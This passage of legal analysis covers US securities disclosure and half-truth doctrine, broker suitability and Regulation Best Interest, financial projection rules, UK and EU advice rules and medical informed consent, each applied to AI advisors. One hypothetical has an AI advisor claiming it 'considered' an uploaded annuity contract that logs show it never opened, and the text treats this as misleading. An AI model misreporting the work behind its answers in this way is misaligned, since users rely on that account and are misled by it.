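Kocinski (2025), in *Navigating Risk Factor Disclosures*, calls the Ninth Circuit the outlier, while the Justice Department called *Bondali* the outlier. The department has the stronger argument on the basic principle that companies may not present a risk as hypothetical once it has materialized, and it cited supporting decisions from the First, Second and Third Circuits. Some courts also require that the past event be almost certain to harm the business, and the Ninth Circuit's rule does reach further than theirs.

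A company can usually avoid the problem by admitting what has happened. The Ninth Circuit, for instance, sided with Twitter, which had told investors that one of its advertising products was "not there yet" but had not disclosed a particular software bug. Ervine reports that the law firm Gibson Dunn recommends a different solution, an introductory paragraph stating that risk factors express beliefs about the future and make no claim about whether the events have already occurred. If courts accept that paragraph, companies could use boilerplate to disclaim the implication that makes a stale warning misleading, which is that the event has not yet happened.

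### What became of the SEC's cases

The SEC has used the same theory. In 2019 Facebook paid $100 million to settle an SEC case over its risk factors relating to Cambridge Analytica. In October 2024 the SEC announced settlements with four technology companies, Unisys, Avaya, Check Point and Mimecast, over how they had described intrusions connected with the hacking of SolarWinds, a software supplier.

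Unisys described cyberattacks as hypothetical although it knew of two intrusions in which hackers took gigabytes of data. Check Point described the risk only in general terms. Avaya and Mimecast disclosed their intrusions but, according to the SEC, played down how much the hackers accessed. Each company paid between $990,000 and $4 million, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

Two of the five commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, dissented. They thought the omitted details were immaterial and feared that companies would start filling their risk factors with trivial incidents. Their side took control of the SEC in 2025, and that November the agency dropped its suit against SolarWinds itself. Ervine and a colleague, John Jenkins, both lawyers, expect the SEC to give such cases low priority for now. If they are right, enforcement will probably depend mostly on private suits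 like the one against Funko.

### Opinions without a basis

An opinion can also be a half-truth. Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, said in its 2005 share offering documents that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later sued the company, alleging that it had taken kickbacks from drug makers. Investors sued under a provision on offering documents that does not require proof of intent to deceive. Omnicare argued that an opinion describes only the speaker's state of mind, so it can be false only if the speaker does not hold it.

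In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court accepted part of this argument. It held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement merely because it turns out to be wrong. But a reasonable investor may infer something about how the speaker reached the opinion, and the opinion can mislead if the speaker omits facts about their inquiry or knowledge that conflict with that inference.

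Justice Kagan's opinion for the Court gave the example of a company that says, "We believe our conduct is lawful," without having consulted a lawyer. The belief may be sincere and even correct, but investors would expect such a statement in an offering document to rest on legal advice. The statement would also mislead them if the company's lawyers had advised the opposite. But a company need not mention one junior lawyer's doubts if six senior colleagues approved, because investors know that opinions often rest on conflicting evidence.

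The Court also said that investors must read an opinion in context, including any hedges and disclaimers. Omnicare had noted that the federal government had expressed concerns about rebates from drug makers, and the Court told the lower courts to take such passages into account. A hedge can therefore keep an opinion from misleading readers by correcting what they would otherwise assume about its basis. Formality matters too, because people expect more research behind a formal document than behind an offhand remark.

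### A 12% error rate behind "can make mistakes"

Suppose a provider tests its AI advisor on 1,000 questions about drug doses and finds that it gets 120 wrong. The provider keeps displaying the notice "This system can make mistakes" under every chat. Securities law does not cover this notice, but its ban on half-truths could serve as a model.

The comparison with *Funko* is weaker than it first appears. "We could have excess inventory" suggests that the company does not have it now, but an AI notice that the system "can make mistakes" describes a general tendency, and few users would conclude that it has never made one. A better complaint is that the notice misleads people about how common mistakes are. A court should rely on experiments, not assumptions, to decide whether it does.

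*Funko* would apply more directly if the provider wrote, "If our safety checks fail, the system could give a wrong dose." If those checks had already let through the 120 wrong answers, the provider would be describing a known failure as only a possibility.

Even an accurate number can be a half-truth. Suppose an advisor gets 12% of dosage questions and 1.5% of all other questions wrong. If dosage questions make up 5% of the total, its overall error rate is about 2%. A notice that "about 2% of answers are wrong" would be true, but someone asking about a dose would face six times that risk. The provider should give that person the 12% figure and explain what counted as an error, since a missing instruction to take a tablet with food is less serious than a tenfold overdose.

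A ban on half-truths would also give providers a reason not to run such tests. A provider that had never measured its dosage errors would have no figure to conceal, and it would be hard to show that it had been deliberately reckless. Under *Macquarie*, a provider could also avoid making a misleading statement about its error rate by removing the notice. The ban would work only alongside a separate duty to measure and report errors.

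### A considered view when nothing was checked

Suppose someone uploads an annuity contract, under which an insurer pays them an income, and asks whether they can withdraw $20,000 next month without a penalty. The AI advisor answers, "Having considered your contract, I believe you can," but the provider's logs show that the advisor never opened the file.

The opening words are a false statement of fact, and adding "I believe" does not change that. A harder case is an advisor that says only, "In my view, you can withdraw it without a penalty," because it does not explicitly claim to have read the contract. But the person supplied the contract and asked about its terms, so they would reasonably assume that the view was based on it. Under *Omnicare*, the answer could mislead even if the withdrawal carried no penalty.

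This test is practical for AI advisors because nobody has to decide whether software can sincerely believe anything. A court or regulator would ask what work the user would assume was behind the answer, then check the logs to see whether the advisor had done it. The result would be different if the user had asked, without uploading anything, whether annuities usually charge for early withdrawals, because most people would accept a reply from general knowledge.

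The wording of the hedge also matters. "I could be wrong" lowers the advisor's stated confidence, but the user may still think the advisor read the contract and found it unclear. If the advisor instead says "I haven't opened your contract, but many annuities let you withdraw up to 10% a year without a charge," the user learns that it hasn't read the contract and knows what to check. A notice elsewhere on the screen that answers "may not reflect uploaded documents" would count as part of the context, but it should carry little weight if the reply appears to answer a question about this particular contract.

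## Suitability: advice that must fit the person

The rules on forecasts and half-truths govern what a speaker says. When a broker recommends an investment, US rules also apply to the recommendation itself. Under the traditional standard, called suitability, a recommendation must have a reasonable basis and fit the particular customer.

### The three parts of suitability

The standard comes from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates US broker-dealers under the SEC's supervision. Its Rule 2111, *2111. Suitability*, imposes three obligations.

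Reasonable-basis suitability requires a broker to have grounds, based on reasonable research, to believe that a product suits at least some investors. A broker who does not understand a product's risks and rewards breaks the rule by recommending it to anyone.

Customer-specific suitability is about whether a product fits the person. The broker must make a reasonable effort to learn the customer's age, other investments, financial situation and needs, tax status, objectives, investment experience, time horizon, need for ready cash and tolerance for risk, and must also consider anything else the customer discloses. The broker must then have grounds to believe that the recommendation suits this customer and that the customer can afford it.

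Quantitative suitability concerns a series of trades that might each be acceptable alone but are excessive together. One warning sign is a high cost-equity ratio, which is a year's trading costs divided by the average value of the account. If a customer whose account averages $40,000 pays $8,000 in costs over a year, the investments must gain 20% to break even.

FINRA Rule 2111 allows a broker to make a recommendation only when the broker has enough information about the customer to believe it suitable. A broker who lacks important facts must ask for them or hold back, and cannot instead add a hedge such as "this may not suit everyone". FINRA's guidance requires a broker who skips one of the facts listed in the rule to record a specific reason why it is irrelevant.

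### Regulation Best Interest and the fiduciary duty

Since June 2020, Rule 2111 has mostly covered institutions and other customers that are not individuals investing for themselves. Brokers who make recommendations to individuals must instead follow the SEC's Regulation Best Interest, which has four obligations:

- Disclosure: the broker must tell the customer in writing about fees, conflicts of interest and the limits of the service.
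- Care: the broker must understand the recommendation and have grounds to believe that it is in this customer's best interest. This keeps the three parts of suitability but raises the standard, and it makes cost a required consideration.
- Conflict of interest: the firm must identify its conflicts and disclose or eliminate them. It must also limit incentives for individual brokers to put themselves first, and it may not run sales contests for particular securities over a limited period.
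- Compliance: the firm must have written policies to make all this happen.

Suppose two funds track the same index, but one charges 0.05% a year and the other 0.85%. On $40,000, the annual fees are $20 and $340. A broker could often defend either fund as suitable under the old standard, but would need a good reason to recommend the expensive one under Regulation Best Interest.

An investment adviser's fiduciary duty differs from a broker's duty mainly in how long it lasts. A broker's duty applies when the broker makes a recommendation, while an adviser's covers the whole relationship. If a customer loses their job three months after buying a fund, a broker usually has no duty to revisit the purchase, but an adviser who manages the account does. An AI advisor that answers one question is like the broker in this respect, while an assistant that remembers its user and monitors their bank account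 is closer to the adviser.

An adviser can keep a conflict of interest if the adviser discloses it and the client understands it and consents. But the SEC holds that neither advisers nor brokers can meet their duty of care through disclosure alone.

### A retiree who heard every warning

A 74-year-old has $300,000 in savings and withdraws $18,000 a year to supplement a pension. A broker recommends putting $200,000 into a property fund that allows no withdrawals for seven years. The broker explains the restriction, says the fund depends on office rents in two cities, estimates a one-in-three chance of losing money, and answers every question. The retiree signs a form confirming all of this.

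This warning is better than any the companies in the safe harbor cases wrote. It names the important factors and gives a probability, which the 1995 Act does not require. The recommendation is still unsuitable because, at the current rate of spending and ignoring interest, the remaining $100,000 will run out in about five and a half years, a year and a half before the fund unlocks.

The signed form does not excuse the broker, because brokers cannot disclaim their responsibilities under Rule 2111 and customers cannot waive the protection of Regulation Best Interest. Even if the fund doubled in value, the broker would still have recommended it without a reasonable basis for thinking it suited this customer. A recommendation to invest $20,000 might be suitable, since the other $280,000 would cover more than 15 years of withdrawals.

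These standards leave an informed adult free to take the risk. They cover recommendations, so a retiree who asks for the fund unprompted can generally still buy it. But a broker who recommends the fund is responsible for judging that it fits the customer, even after giving a good warning that would excuse the broker under a safe harbor.

### Forecasts made by machines

FINRA's Rule 2210 also generally bans brokers from projecting an investment's performance in communications with the public. According to *Hybrid RIAs to get a head start on FINRA performance projections rule* (Almazora, 2026), the ban had only three exceptions until October 2026: worked examples of mathematical principles, some investment analysis tools, and price targets in analysts' research.

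A February 2026 SEC notice explains that the first exception covers a calculator that works out the result of assumed figures without predicting how likely those figures are. A broker's chatbot could therefore tell a customer that $40,000 growing at 8% becomes $43,200 after a year. If it said "I expect a gain of about 8%," that would be a projection, and a list of risks would not make it permissible.

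The exception for analysis tools comes closest to a rule for AI advisors. FINRA's *2214. Requirements for the Use of Investment Analysis Tools* covers interactive tools that use simulations and statistics to show how likely different investment outcomes are. One example would be a retirement planner that reports an 82% chance of savings lasting to age 90. The tool must explain its method, limitations and main assumptions, and note that results can vary with each use and over time. If relevant, it must also state which investments it considered and whether it favors any.

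The tool must also display a fixed notice, headed "IMPORTANT", that its projections are "hypothetical in nature", do not reflect actual results and "are not guarantees of future results". This notice is boilerplate, since it applies equally to good and bad simulations. The explanation of assumptions can be informative. For example, if the tool assumes 2% inflation, a user who expects 4% knows that 82% is too high. Even with every disclosure, the tool's recommendations must meet the suitability standard or other applicable rules.

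### The 2026 change to the ban on projections

In October 2026 the SEC approved a fourth exception to Rule 2210, which lets brokers publish projections and target returns on three conditions. The firm must have written policies to ensure that a projection is relevant to the likely finances and objectives of its intended audience. It must give that audience enough information to understand the assumptions, risks and limitations. It must also keep records of where the projection came from.

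FINRA first raised the idea in 2017. An earlier version, proposed in 2023, would have required firms to state prominently that projections were hypothetical and not guaranteed. *Unfinished Business* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morgan Lewis, reports that FINRA dropped this requirement because firms would already have to explain a projection's limitations.

The February 2026 proposal still required disclosure of whether a figure was net of fees and why results might differ from it. FINRA removed both requirements after industry groups objected. FINRA's *Response to Comments* (2026) explains that they might be too narrow, because different projections may need different explanations to avoid misleading people. This is a good argument against scripted warnings, and it applies equally to the fixed notice in Rule 2214, which FINRA kept.

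FINRA also removed an explicit requirement that projections have a reasonable basis. It argued that its general standards already ban unwarranted forecasts, and that it could think of no baseless projection that would meet them. The change may therefore have little effect on which projections are allowed. But an explicit requirement would have been easier for firms to understand and for examiners to check, especially since the proposal also required firms to keep records supporting their assumptions, while the final version requires them to record only the source.

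The exception will rarely help ordinary investors. FINRA intends projections for people with the expertise and resources to analyze them. It says brokers generally may not send them to a mass retail audience, because a broker could not form any expectation about that audience's finances or objectives. According to Chief Investment Officer's *Broker/Dealer Firms Receive Green Light on Projecting Investment Performance*, the state regulators' association asked FINRA for a stricter rule that would let retail investors see projections only alongside a recommendation. FINRA refused, replying that Regulation Best Interest already protects retail customers who receive recommendations and that FINRA's other standards protect the rest.

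A chatbot does not fit neatly into FINRA's distinction between a mass audience and a chosen one. Millions of people may use it, but it can ask each of them about their finances in a separate conversation. If it asked the right questions, an AI advisor could therefore form an expectation that its advice fits the user, which FINRA says a broadcaster cannot do for its audience. Most users would still lack the expertise that FINRA expects.

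FINRA requires a broker who passes on another firm's projection to evaluate the source and check whether the available information supports the figure, though the broker need not verify every assumption. By that standard, an AI advisor that found a fund manager's 12% forecast on the web would have to make the same checks before repeating it, even with an accurate attribution.

### British and European advice rules

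The UK's Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, adds a requirement that the US rules lack. Financial firms must communicate in a way that retail customers can understand and use to make informed decisions. Where appropriate, firms must test communications on customers before wider use and monitor the effects afterward.

For example, a firm that estimates a 25% chance of loss might tell customers, "There is a real chance you could lose money." It could show that sentence to 500 customers and ask each what chance of loss it describes. If most answer 5%, the sentence has failed, even though it is true and a lawyer might approve it. Researchers use the same kind of test to measure how much confidence a hedge expresses. The phrase "where appropriate" gives firms some latitude, however. An AI advisor also rarely words two answers identically, so a firm would have to test samples of its output.

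In the European Union, a firm that advises a retail client must provide a suitability report, normally before the transaction. The report outlines the advice and explains how it fits the client's objectives and circumstances, including time horizon, knowledge and experience, attitude to risk and ability to bear losses. If the firm cannot get the information it needs to assess suitability, it must not make a recommendation. Using an automated system does not reduce the firm's responsibility.

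A language model could write a suitability report in seconds, but the result could be boilerplate that fits every client, such as "This fund matches your objectives and risk profile." A useful report might read, "You need this $40,000 for a house deposit next spring, and a fall of 12% would leave you $4,800 short, so I suggest a savings account." The client can check each fact and correct any that are wrong, which is harder to do with a bare statement of confidence.

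### When an answer becomes a recommendation

Suitability rules and Regulation Best Interest apply only to recommendations. FINRA has no fixed definition of a recommendation and judges each communication by its facts and circumstances. It mainly considers whether a customer would reasonably take the communication as a suggestion to act or refrain from acting. The more closely a communication is tailored to the customer, the more likely it is to count as a recommendation.

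Rule 2111 does not cover several kinds of answer, as long as they do not recommend a particular security. A broker can explain diversification, compare the past returns of stocks and bonds, or estimate how much income someone will need in retirement. A broker can also present a general model for dividing money among types of investment if it rests on accepted theory and discloses its important assumptions. An explicit suggestion to keep a particular security counts as a recommendation, even though the customer buys and sells nothing.

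By these tests, AI advisors often make recommendations. "Index funds spread your money across many companies" is education, but "At 34, with $40,000 and no debts, I'd put it in this fund" is a recommendation, though not legally one. A user might also ask ten questions about risk, fees and retirement, get educational answers to all of them, and then ask which of two funds best fits what the advisor has said. FINRA would consider the answers together, because material that is harmless alone can become a recommendation when combined with other communications.

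Adding "this is not financial advice" should make little difference to an answer that names a fund and tells the user to buy it, because the answer is still clearly a suggestion. A disclaimer is part of the context and might help show that a vague answer was only meant to educate.

These tests do not apply to most providers of general-purpose chatbots, because FINRA regulates only its member firms and Regulation Best Interest covers only broker-dealers. However, a brokerage that offers a chatbot to its customers remains responsible for what the chatbot recommends.

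### Whether advice can fit someone the advisor knows little about

A user might write, "I'm 34 and I have $40,000. Should I put it in a stock market fund?" This gives their age and one figure about their finances, but not when they will need the money, whether they have debts or how they would react to a loss. If an AI advisor replies "Yes", its advice almost certainly fails the customer-specific test, even if the fund would be a good choice for most 34-year-olds.

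Recommending a share fund to someone who needs the money next spring to buy a house would be unsuitable, even with an accurate warning that the fund might lose 12%. The warning would be equally accurate for someone saving for retirement, but that person would not need the money so soon. The advisor could identify the problem by asking, "When will you need the money?"

The advisor does not always have to ask, because it may already have the facts. The user might have mentioned the house purchase last week, or connected a bank account that shows a large credit card balance. What matters under Rule 2111 is what a broker knows and how diligently they sought it, whether or not they used a questionnaire. But old information can be wrong, so an advisor that relies on it should say so: "You told me in March that you were saving for a house. Is that still the plan?"

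An AI advisor could also give a conditional answer, such as "If you won't need this money for ten years and have no expensive debt, a stock market fund is reasonable. If you need it within three years, keep it in savings." The user then picks the branch that applies. This is much better than a flat "yes", and for a simple decision it may work as well as asking the user for the facts. It works less well when the user doesn't know a relevant fact, such as their tax position, or when there are too many combinations to list. Strictly, a broker must find out the facts and match the advice to them, so a conditional answer would meet the rule only if it were general enough not to count as a recommendation.

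In February 2017, the SEC's staff issued guidance on robo-advisers, automated services that choose investments from clients' answers to an online questionnaire. Some of these services had little or no human contact with clients. The staff suggested that firms consider whether their questions gathered enough information, whether clients could understand them, and whether the system detected inconsistent answers, such as a client claiming a high tolerance for risk but saying they would sell everything after a 10% fall. The staff also wanted firms to explain the assumptions and limitations of their algorithms.

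A conversational system can do some of this better than a form, since it can explain a question or follow up on a contradiction. But its flexibility also makes it less consistent. A questionnaire asks every client about time horizon, while a chatbot may ask one user and not another. A chatbot with no record of earlier conversations also cannot check for excessive trading, because it cannot tell whether its latest suggestion would be the user's first trade this year or the thirtieth.

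A regulator could test for fit without inspecting the model's weights by submitting the same question from invented users who differ in one important fact, such as whether they need the money in one year or in thirty. If the advisor recommended the same fund to both, its advice would not depend on that fact. Different answers would not prove that either was suitable, so someone with financial expertise would still have to judge them. The test also needs users who leave the fact out, because a system may handle a time horizon well when told about it but never ask for it.

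A user who wants a quick answer may not put up with nine questions, and a provider facing a strict duty to ask them might block financial questions altogether. Rule 2111's allowance for skipping irrelevant facts offers a partial solution. Someone choosing between two index funds that differ only in their fees probably does not need to give their age, but someone choosing between a fund and a savings account does need to say when they will spend the money.

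### What regulators want from chatbots now

UK regulators have addressed general-purpose chatbots most directly. On October 19, 2026, Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, asked their providers to add "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" to financial information and advice. EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026) reports that the FCA considers these chatbots outside its remit, but that tools built specifically for financial advice would probably fall within it.

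The FCA has evidence that people misunderstand this boundary. It surveyed 666 adults aged 18 to 40 who owned or were considering investments, and found that 44% of the younger respondents wrongly believed AI-generated financial information was regulated. In a separate survey of 5,026 consumers, only 40% knew they would have no formal route to redress after advice from a general-purpose tool. A disclaimer could correct both mistakes if people read it, but it would not tell them whether the advisor had asked enough about their circumstances.

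The boundary itself is disputed. *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* (Fatchett, 2026), a solicitor's commentary, calls for serious scrutiny of the FCA's view that users of general-purpose AI are not receiving regulated advice. The criticism has some force, because a user who receives a recommendation tailored to their savings is in much the same position whether the tool is general-purpose or built for financial advice. According to Skadden's *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026), the Mills Review nevertheless considered a boundary based on regulated activities broadly sound, and found it under pressure mainly where general-purpose AI outside the boundary shapes consumers' decisions.

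For firms it regulates, the FCA plans no extra rules for AI and relies on existing ones such as the Consumer Duty. In November 2026 it issued a statement on AI agents, systems that can act on a customer's behalf. O’Hanlon (2026) reported the FCA's warning that firms must communicate transparently in *FCA emphasises ‘consumer transparency’ in AI expectations*.

US regulators have likewise focused on the firms they already supervise. FINRA reminded its members in 2024 that its rules apply to their use of generative AI, as they do to any other technology. In June 2025 the SEC withdrew a proposal that would have required brokers and advisers to eliminate or neutralize conflicts of interest in their predictive technology.

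## Informed consent: which risks a patient must be told

A broker who recommends an investment must judge that it suits the customer. Doctors have a similar responsibility for the treatments they recommend, but the law leaves the final decision to the patient, who may refuse even a treatment that would almost certainly help. The rules of informed consent determine what the doctor must tell the patient before that decision. Courts have long disagreed about whether to base the standard on what doctors usually say or on what patients need to know.

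Under the reasonable-doctor standard, a doctor must disclose what a responsible doctor would disclose in the same circumstances. A patient who sues will usually lose if reputable doctors testify that they would not have disclosed the risk either. Under the reasonable-patient standard, the doctor must disclose what a reasonable person in the patient's position would want to know before deciding. Doctors still testify about which risks exist and how often they occur, but a judge or jury decides whether the patient should have been told about them.

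### Three undisclosed risks

In early 1959 Jerry Canterbury, a 19-year-old FBI clerk, saw the neurosurgeon William Spence about severe pain between his shoulder blades. Spence recommended removing the back of a vertebra and did not mention that this could paralyze him. When Canterbury's mother asked whether the operation was serious, Spence replied that it was no more serious than any other. The day after the operation Canterbury fell from his hospital bed. Within hours he could not move his legs, and he still needed crutches nine years later.

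In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), the surgeon, Spence, testified that about 1% of operations like the one he performed lead to paralysis, which he called "a very slight possibility". He thought it was bad practice to tell patients because the news might scare them away from surgery they needed. The trial judge ended the case before it reached the jury, but the D.C. Circuit ordered a new trial.

Most US courts at the time required a doctor to disclose only what other doctors customarily disclosed. Judge Robinson doubted that any real custom existed, because patients differ so much, and feared that doctors would present their personal opinions as custom. He also thought that a standard set by doctors would undermine the patient's right to decide. He left the jury to decide whether Spence should have disclosed the 1% risk of paralysis, and did not rule that a surgeon must always disclose a risk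 of that size.

Maree Whitaker had been almost blind in her right eye since an injury at age nine. In 1984 an Australian surgeon, Christopher Rogers, told her that an operation would improve the eye's appearance and probably restore much of its sight. The operation restored no sight and set off an inflammation that blinded her good left eye. Such inflammation occurs about once in 14,000 of these operations, or slightly more often after an earlier injury like hers.

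Whitaker questioned her surgeon, Rogers, "incessantly" about complications and asked whether her good eye could be covered during surgery to protect it. But she never asked whether operating on one eye could harm the other, and some doctors testified that Rogers needed to warn her only if she asked that exact question. In *Rogers v. Whitaker* (1992), the High Court of Australia called this view "curious" and upheld an award of about A$808,000.

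Nadine Montgomery, who had diabetes and was just over five feet tall, gave birth in Scotland in 1999. Diabetic women tend to have large babies, and in 9 to 10% of their vaginal deliveries the baby's shoulders get stuck, an emergency called shoulder dystocia. About 1 in 500 of these emergencies injures the nerves of the baby's arm, and fewer than 1 in 1,000 causes brain damage or death by cutting off oxygen.

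Her obstetrician, Dina McLellan, mentioned none of this, although Montgomery had said more than once she was worried about the baby's size. McLellan explained that diabetic women would all ask for a caesarean if she warned them, which she did not think was in their interests. Montgomery's son was stuck for 12 minutes and was left with cerebral palsy and a paralyzed arm.

The Scottish courts applied the reasonable-doctor standard and rejected Montgomery's claim because grave injury to the baby was so unlikely. The UK Supreme Court reversed them in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015) and adopted the reasonable-patient standard. The judges considered shoulder dystocia itself a risk that her obstetrician, McLellan, should have disclosed, since this emergency can injure the mother and may require traumatic procedures. By contrast, a planned caesarean carried an extremely small risk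 for the mother and almost none for the baby.

McLellan had also left out the uncertainty in her estimate of the baby's weight. She predicted 3.9 kilograms at birth, just below the 4 kilograms at which she would have offered Montgomery a caesarean. Such estimates can be wrong by 10% either way, so the range ran from about 3.5 to 4.3 kilograms. McLellan ignored this margin because accounting for it would have meant operating on nearly all diabetic mothers. The baby weighed 4.25 kilograms. The court did not base its decision on this omission. But if Montgomery had also known about the 4-kilogram threshold, an estimate of "3.9 kilos, give or take 400 grams" would have shown her that her baby might be over it.

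### What makes a risk material

No percentage threshold explains these cases. The danger to Whitaker's good eye was more than a thousand times less likely than the emergency in *Montgomery*, yet both patients won. A 1% threshold would have excused Rogers. One low enough to include a 1-in-14,000 risk would require surgeons to list so many remote complications that patients might miss the important ones.

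Courts that use the patient standard require doctors to disclose material risks. Under *Canterbury*, a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant when deciding about treatment. The patient's position is judged by what the doctor knows or should know about it. The Australian court added risks that the doctor knows, or should know, would matter to the particular patient, and the UK court adopted both parts. Securities law has a similar test based on the reasonable investor, but it doesn't consider what matters to a particular investor, because a company addresses thousands of strangers.

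The UK Supreme Court held that whether a risk is material "cannot be reduced to percentages" because it also depends on how the harm would affect the patient's life, how much the patient stands to gain, and how safe the alternatives are. Losing an eye is much worse for someone who has only one that works, and Whitaker could have declined the operation without endangering her health. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, similarly requires them to mention a serious harm even if it is very unlikely, and a less serious one if it is frequent.

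In *Rogers* and *Montgomery*, the patients were clearly worried but did not ask exactly the right question. An AI advisor could easily repeat the doctors' mistake by answering only the literal question. Ibuprofen, for example, can harm the kidneys. The risk is small for a healthy adult who takes it for a few days, and a short answer might reasonably omit it. But if the user has mentioned having only one kidney, the individual part of the test would require the advisor to mention the risk, even if the user asked only about back pain.

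Doctors need not mention risks that most people know about, such as infection after surgery, or that the patient has already discovered. Courts judge a doctor's disclosure by what was known at the time, as they do a company's forecast, so doctors are not liable for failing to disclose a risk they could not reasonably have known about. Mrs. Duce, an English patient, developed chronic pain after a hysterectomy in 2008, and her claim failed partly because gynecologists did not yet understand that risk well enough.

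### What the doctor must explain, and when silence is allowed

Besides the material risks of a treatment, the doctor must explain what it involves, its likely benefits, the reasonable alternatives and what will probably happen without treatment. Spence would have had to describe the operation to Canterbury, including the 1% risk of paralysis and the chance that surgery would relieve his pain. He would also have had to discuss other treatments and what might happen if Canterbury lived with the pain.

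The law allows exceptions. In an emergency, a doctor can treat an unconscious patient without discussing risks. Patients can also choose not to hear about them. The most contested exception, therapeutic privilege, lets a doctor withhold information that would seriously harm the patient's health. Spence and McLellan both feared that patients would make the wrong choice if they knew the risks, but courts do not accept that fear as a reason to withhold them. Under *Canterbury*, a doctor who claims an exception must produce evidence for it.

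The exceptions for emergencies and for patients who don't want details would make sense for AI advisors too. An advisor should tell someone who describes heart attack symptoms to call an ambulance before it discusses the risks of treatment. Someone who says "just tell me which painkiller is cheapest" has asked for a short answer, but may not realize what it could leave out. Therapeutic privilege, which lets doctors withhold information they believe would harm the patient, would be much harder to justify for a system that has never examined the user.

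### What a patient who sues must prove

A patient can recover damages for a failure to disclose only if the undisclosed risk occurred and caused harm, and the patient shows that a proper warning would have led to a different decision. Courts assess this last requirement differently. The *Canterbury* court considered what a prudent person in the patient's position would have decided, because it thought that patients who already knew how badly things had turned out could not reliably say what they would have done.

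The Australian and British courts looked at what the actual patient would have done if warned. In a later case, the High Court of Australia noted that causation was never seriously in doubt in *Rogers*, because the trial judge had accepted that Whitaker would have refused the operation. In *Montgomery*, the trial judge found that Montgomery would have gone ahead with a vaginal delivery even if warned. The Supreme Court disagreed, because he had considered how she would have reacted to the tiny risk of grave injury instead of the 9 to 10% risk of dystocia. The court also relied on McLellan's testimony that Montgomery would have asked for a caesarean.

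If the same rules applied to an AI advisor, they would leave most bad answers without a remedy. Suppose the advisor didn't mention the risk of stomach bleeding to 10,000 people who combined ibuprofen with an antidepressant, and 20 of them had a bleed. The other 9,980 would have no claim, and the 20 would have to prove that the drugs caused the bleeding and that a warning would have changed their decision. A regulator could act on all 10,000 answers, even before anyone was harmed.

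### Who decides which alternatives are reasonable

*Montgomery* requires doctors to discuss "reasonable" alternatives but did not settle who decides what is reasonable. The UK Supreme Court's *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2024), decided in July 2023, left that choice mostly to doctors.

Neil McCulloch, 39, had been in the hospital with chest pain when a cardiologist, Dr. Labinjoh, saw him in April 2012. He told her the pain had gone. She did not mention ibuprofen or similar drugs, because he was not in pain and had no clear diagnosis of pericarditis, an inflammation of the sac around the heart. He died four days later. His family argued that she should have told him about the drugs, that he would have taken them, and that they would have saved him.

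Expert witnesses disagreed about whether to prescribe the drugs, but a responsible body of doctors supported Labinjoh's view that they were not a reasonable option. The judges held that this was enough to defeat the claim. In their example, a doctor knows of ten possible treatments and reasonably judges four to be suitable. The doctor must explain all four, along with the option of no treatment if that is reasonable, but need not mention the other six. A court can override the doctor's selection only if the medical opinion behind it is illogical, which is rare.

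The doctor cannot disclose only the treatment they prefer, but they can stay silent about an option they have rejected, even if they know that other responsible doctors would offer it. The family objected that patients might then never hear of a treatment they would have wanted. The judges replied that requiring doctors to discuss options they consider unsuitable would create a conflict in the doctor's role, overload patients and make the law unpredictable.

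The family's objection seems stronger for AI advisors. Patients cannot seek a second opinion about a treatment they have never heard of, and many people consult an AI advisor to learn what their doctor left out. The advisor would not provide the treatment, so it would not face the same conflict, and it could keep its first answer short and give more detail on request. But a duty to list every possible treatment would require it to include quack remedies. A better rule might require an advisor to mention serious professional disagreement, as in "Some cardiologists would try an anti-inflammatory here, but others wouldn't unless you were in pain."

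### Consent as a conversation

Canterbury's mother signed a consent form for her son's first operation after it was over. Her signature could not show that anyone had explained the risks to either of them beforehand. The *Montgomery* court described the doctor's duty as a dialogue in which the patient comes to understand the condition, the options and their risks. A doctor does not fulfill this duty by "bombarding the patient with technical information" or by routinely collecting signatures. A signed form is therefore only evidence that the dialogue took place, and experiments on patients' recall suggest it is often weak evidence.

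The judges considered several objections to this approach, including that doctors lack the time and would warn defensively. They replied that official guidance had long required much the same, and that a legal duty was needed to make even hurried doctors stop and talk. Lack of time is less of a problem for an AI advisor, which can answer follow-up questions for as long as the user likes. But defensive warnings are a bigger problem, because a provider can add a paragraph of them to millions of answers at almost no cost. Under *Montgomery*, at least, a doctor does not fulfil the duty to inform by giving a warning that the patient cannot be expected to understand.

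US rules for research on human subjects go further and regulate the order of the information. The 2018 revision of the Common Rule, which covers research that federal agencies conduct or support, took effect in January 2019, according to *Key Information*, a guide from BYU's ethics board (IRB). Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *45 CFR 46.116* (2019), consent must begin with a short presentation of the information most likely to help people understand why they might or might not want to take part. The rest must also explain those reasons and not "merely provide lists of isolated facts". Researchers must give people a chance to discuss what they have read and may not ask them to give up legal rights.

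SACHRP, a federal advisory committee, saw the change as a chance to fix forms that had become "stagnant and overburdened with competing purposes". Most clinical forms followed the order of the items in the regulations. *How are US institutions implementing the new key information requirement?* (2020), which reviewed templates from 46 medical institutions, pointed out that the new rule leaves researchers to decide which facts are key. A cancer trial and a sleep study can therefore begin with different facts, but a cautious institution can also call nearly everything key.

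For an AI advisor, a similar rule would put the most important uncertainty at the start of an answer. Someone who asks whether to stop taking a blood thinner before dental work might read, "Don't stop it without checking with whoever prescribed it, because stopping could cause a clot. Whether you need to stop at all depends on the procedure, which you haven't told me." The same warning would be much less useful after six paragraphs on dental hygiene.

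### The European scale for side effects

Words such as "common" and "rare" mean different things to different people, so the European Commission gives them fixed meanings in the official product information that doctors use. *Adverse Drug Reactions in Summaries of Product Characteristics and Patient Information Leaflets*, from Croatia's medicines agency, HALMED, attributes these categories to an international working group called CIOMS III. The European Medicines Agency's *QRD product information annotated template* recommends simpler wording for the leaflet in the medicine box.

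| Term | Share of patients affected | Wording in the patient leaflet |
|---|---|---|
| Very common | 10% or more | may affect more than 1 in 10 people |
| Common | 1% to just under 10% | may affect up to 1 in 10 people |
| Uncommon | 0.1% to just under 1% | may affect up to 1 in 100 people |
| Rare | 0.01% to just under 0.1% | may affect up to 1 in 1,000 people |
| Very rare | under 0.01% | may affect up to 1 in 10,000 people |
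| Not known | no estimate possible | frequency cannot be estimated from the available data |

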